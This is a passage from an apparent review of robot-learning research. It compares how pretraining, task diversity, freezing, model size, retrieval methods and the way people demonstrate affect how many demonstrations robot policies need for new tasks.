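On five long simulated tasks that were not in the pretraining data, the fine-tuned policies matched those trained from scratch with less than 30% of the demonstrations, a figure the team interpolated between the amounts of data it tested. On one real task, setting a breakfast table, a policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations completed a larger share of the steps than one trained from scratch on all of them. The team compared steps because the policy trained from scratch never finished the whole task. The saving in demonstrations was therefore more than threefold in simulation and more than sixfold on the real task. *Physical AI* (2026), a review that cites a later version of the study, estimates the saving at threefold to fivefold.

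Pretraining did not help on every task. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy succeeded 33.5% of the time and did worse than the policy trained from scratch. In 89 of 200 runs the robot never left its starting position. After the evaluations, the TRI LBM Team also found an error in how it had scaled the pretraining data. The team's statistical tests cover the randomness of the trials but not the variation from retraining each policy.

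Nasiriany and colleagues report a similar saving in their kitchen simulation. Averaged over 50 target tasks, kitchen pretraining followed by 50 demonstrations per task gave a success rate of 35.9%, compared with 34.3% from 150 demonstrations without it. But 34 of those tasks were also in the pretraining data. The table shows the success rates for the other 16.

| Kitchen pretraining data | 50 demonstrations per new task | 500 demonstrations per new task |
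|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 33.3% |
| 50 tasks, human demonstrations | 23.8% | 38.5% |
| 300 tasks, human demonstrations | 32.3% | 44.0% |
| 300 tasks, plus synthetic data for 60 | 22.7% | 42.1% |

With pretraining on human demonstrations of 300 tasks, 50 demonstrations of a new task were almost as good as 500 without pretraining, a nearly tenfold saving and much more than the average suggests. With the synthetic data added, the saving on these tasks falls to about a factor of two.

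The advantage can disappear when demonstrations are plentiful. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares four policies on one pick-and-place task with a low-cost arm. A large pretrained model was far ahead with a few dozen demonstrations, but a small network trained from scratch did at least as well with a hundred or more. Theory predicts a similar crossover for a frozen representation, but the cause here may be different. The training recipes were fixed, so the large model may have needed longer training.

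### More tasks or just more data?

In the kitchen simulation, going from 50 to 300 pretraining tasks also raised the number of human demonstrations from 5,000 to 30,000. In the Toyota study, policies did better on new tasks after pretraining on 50% of the institute's tasks than on 25%, and better still on 100%, but each step also added data. Neither comparison can separate the effect of the number of tasks, T, from that of the total amount of data, nT.

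More data alone may not be enough. Nasiriany and colleagues generated 10,000 synthetic demonstrations for each of 60 tasks already in the human data. Adding them lowered the success rate on new tasks from 32.3% to 22.7% with 50 demonstrations of each new task. The team attributes the drop to the uneven quality of the generated demonstrations, so this result does not isolate the effect of volume either.

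Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, come much closer to the comparison the theory calls for. They started from a collection of over a million real-robot demonstrations and made three pretraining sets, each a tenth of its size:

- demonstrations from 10% of the scenes;
- demonstrations of the 10% of tasks most relevant to the test tasks;
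- a random 10% of the demonstrations of every task.

Each pretrained model was fine-tuned on the same demonstrations of four tasks: wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich. Each model had 30 trials per task, and its score was the average credit for the steps it completed. Pretraining on the set with few scenes gave a score of 0.33, on the set with few tasks 0.36, and on the set with all tasks 0.46. Without pretraining, the score was 0.28. The most varied set gave the highest score even though a smaller share of its demonstrations contained the skills the test tasks needed, 59% compared with 71% in the set of relevant tasks.

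This is good evidence that variety matters apart from volume. It supports the shared-representation explanation, in which the source tasks must use every direction of the representation. When the objects, surroundings or visual distractions changed, variety of scenes mattered more than variety of skills. That also fits the theory, in which making the same sandwich in another kitchen is a different task. But the experiment had only four test tasks, and it does not show whether the gain comes from better features or from better movements in the pretrained action layers.

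With variety maintained, more data still helped, but slowly: the score rose to 0.53 with 250,000 demonstrations and 0.58 with a million. Shi and colleagues fit a curve in which the distance from a perfect score falls as the number of pretraining demonstrations to the power −0.08. At that rate, halving the distance takes about 5,800 times as much data. The terms in the theorems fall with a power of −0.5 or −1, but they describe excess risk, while the distance from a perfect score also includes failures that no amount of pretraining would remove.

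*π0.7* (2026), which describes a robot foundation model from the company Physical Intelligence, reports a second controlled test. The researchers trained one version of the model without the fifth of their robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks and, as a control, another without a random fifth. On short tasks for which they had collected no data, the first version did significantly worse than the control. They caution that it is hard to be sure which tasks are really new in such a large collection.

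Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, found no consistent benefit from task variety. They started with 7,000 demonstrations of 70 simulated tasks and added ten demonstrations of each of 736 others. The additions did not significantly change the performance of π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, on any of five test suites. For its predecessor, π0, success with objects in new positions rose from 42% to 54%, but success with new categories of object fell from 11.6% to 8.7%.

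This result need not contradict the others, for at least three reasons. The added tasks used the same verbs with different objects, so they may have exercised few new directions of the representation. The number of training steps stayed the same, so training used each original demonstration about half as often. Both models already had broad robot pretraining. The experiment and the π0.7 test also both measured success without further training on the new tasks, so neither shows directly how many demonstrations variety saves.

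### Does the saving survive freezing?

The theory and the small simulations of 2016 and 2020 use a frozen representation with a small new head, but engineers usually fine-tune large robot models, often updating every weight. If most of a model's performance on the new task comes from changes made during fine-tuning, needing fewer demonstrations is weak evidence that the pretrained features suit the task as they are.

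Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, tested for this saving in six vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each combines a vision-language model, trained on images and text, with layers that produce actions. The test tasks came from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that groups tasks into suites of ten. In one experiment, they froze the vision-language part and trained only the action layers on all the demonstrations in a suite.

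Freezing lowered the scores of both π0 and π0.5 by about 23 percentage points, to about 74%, on the suite that varies the layout of objects. On the suite of long tasks, π0 fell from 85% to 30% and π0.5 from 98% to 47%. Three versions of GR00T, a family of models from NVIDIA, changed by no more than six points on either suite.

Chand and Villa Floran suggest that the difference comes from pretraining. GR00T's developers also kept its vision-language part largely frozen during pretraining, so its action layers learned to work with fixed features. In π0 and π0.5, both parts were trained together. GR00T and the π models also differ in data and design, so the experiment does not prove this explanation.

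The GR00T result shows that frozen features can be good enough for new tasks, but the setup differs from the theory. The frozen part learned mostly from images and text, while the part that learned from earlier robot tasks keeps training on the new one. The action layers are also large, with more than a billion weights in these three GR00T models and 578 million in π0, and they start from pretrained values. The theory's linear head has only K weights per output and is trained from scratch. The frozen runs used about 400 demonstrations per suite, so they show how much freezing reduces performance but not how many demonstrations it saves.

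Two other results indicate that the features need to come from suitable data. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt Using Minimal Data?* (2026) reports that a policy given one demonstration of each of ten long tasks, with features from a standard image network, had some success on only three. A robot model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations learned the rough course of the tasks, although it needed practice to become reliable. Wilcox and colleagues compared π0 with a model of the same design that had no robot pretraining. After both were fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, π0 averaged 31.7% with one arm, against 22.8% for the other model, but 29.6% against 30.4% with two arms. Robot pretraining therefore helped only with one arm, although π0's pretraining data included similar two-armed robots.

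The choice of which weights to train can matter more than any of this. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, changing which weights were trained raised the largest model's success rate from 4% to 65%.

### Better recipes, larger models and longer training

π0 and π0.5 have the same basic design, but π0.5 had a more varied diet in pretraining, including web data and descriptions of subtasks. Chand and Villa Floran found that it needs two to five times fewer demonstrations. On the long tasks, π0.5 succeeded 63.5% of the time after 25 demonstrations for the whole suite, while π0 reached 49.8% after 100. In the tests by Wilcox and colleagues, π0.5 with ten demonstrations per task consistently did better than π0 with 100. These comparisons rule out a difference in architecture as the main cause. They do not identify which change in pretraining was responsible, so they fit a better shared representation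 and several other explanations equally well.

Model size is another possible cause. *ScaleVLA* (2026) compares a vision-language model with 2 billion weights to one with 552 billion, using five demonstrations per task on two LIBERO suites.

| Suite | Training steps | 2 billion weights | 552 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 5,000 | 39.4% | 77.4% |
| Goal | 20,000 | 67.4% | 77.2% |
| Long | 5,000 | 24.0% | 62.2% |
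| Long | 20,000 | 50.6% | 71.8% |

The larger model performed much better than the smaller one with the same few demonstrations, but about three-quarters of its lead on the Goal suite, and almost half on the long tasks, disappeared when both models trained four times as long. Stopping training early can therefore make slow learning look like a need for more demonstrations. The two models also differ in ways other than size.

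Larger action layers and more pretraining data do not guarantee a saving either. GR00T N1.6 and N1.7 have more of both than N1.5, but after 25 demonstrations they succeeded 5% to 28% of the time on the three suites of short tasks, while N1.5 succeeded 36% to 47% of the time. With all the demonstrations, the three models were within a few points of each other. Chand and Villa Floran report the best checkpoint of each training run, which makes all the success rates somewhat optimistic. They also used one selection of demonstrations per family.

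### Learning a thousand tasks from one demonstration each

Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, achieve high data efficiency in a different way, by splitting each motion into two phases. In the alignment phase, the robot moves its gripper to the right position relative to the object, and the exact path does not matter. In the interaction phase, it performs the manipulation, such as inserting a plug, which requires precise motion.

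For each phase they compared behaviour cloning with retrieval. A retrieval method keeps all the demonstrations and selects the one whose description and object shape best match the present situation. It then estimates how the object's position differs from the one in the demonstration, moves the gripper to the corresponding place and replays the recorded motion, without fitting anything to the new task.

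The study split each motion into two phases and tested every combination of retrieval and cloning for those phases against a single cloned policy for the whole motion, using 3,450 real-world runs. In one experiment, the robot received between one and 50 demonstrations of each of 12 tasks and was tested on those tasks and on eight others with unfamiliar objects. With fewer than ten demonstrations per task, splitting the motion made learning about ten times as data-efficient. Retrieval did better than cloning in both phases. Using retrieval for both phases, with three demonstrations per task, gave a higher success rate than any other method with 50.

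This saving cannot come from sharing across tasks alone, because the single cloned policy also learned all the tasks together. Splitting the motion helped even when both cases used the same kind of network for cloning. The saving probably comes from the structure that the researchers built in by hand, which the learner then didn't have to discover. Retrieval uses a learned representation to compare shapes, much as Thrun's early method did to compare pictures, but it replaces the fitted head with a stored demonstration.

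The method assumes a single interaction with one object, which the system must first pick out from the camera image. The split policies improved little as they approached 50 demonstrations per task, while the single policy was improving faster, and Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake them with enough data. The single policy also coped better when they spread a fixed total of 150 demonstrations over more tasks. Each method had only three trials per task, so small differences between methods are not reliable.

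They then used retrieval for both phases to teach a robot 1,000 everyday tasks with one demonstration each, in less than 24 hours of a person's time. Earlier systems that learned many tasks together by behavioral cloning averaged 175 to 250 demonstrations per task.

### What the demonstrator knows

The way people demonstrate a task also affects how well it transfers. Zisselman and colleagues found better transfer when the demonstrators were "blindfolded". For the peg-insertion robot, a mask over the hole in the camera images hid its shape from the demonstrators. Blindfolding also helped in a harder version of the maze game, in which the player must collect coloured keys to open locks.

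These experiments suggest that transfer also depends on how the expert demonstrates. They do not test the shared-representation explanation, because both groups of demonstrators covered the same kinds of tasks and the learning method did not change. In the bound of Zisselman and colleagues, the error from having few source tasks is proportional to √(I/T), where I measures how much the expert relies on knowing the particular task and T is the number of source tasks. Reducing I to a quarter lowers this error as much as having four times as many source tasks, provided that the expert can still do the task well. Theorem 2 of Maurer and colleagues treats the expert's behaviour as part of the task and has no term that a better way of demonstrating would reduce.

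Differences between demonstrators can also waste data. Shi and colleagues noticed that people follow the same path at different speeds, so the learner is given conflicting actions to imitate in nearly identical situations. They trained a small model to predict the usual speed in each situation and rescaled the recorded motions to match. Doing this in both pretraining and fine-tuning raised the average score on their four tasks from 0.46 to 0.53, as much as they had gained by using 2.5 times as many pretraining demonstrations.
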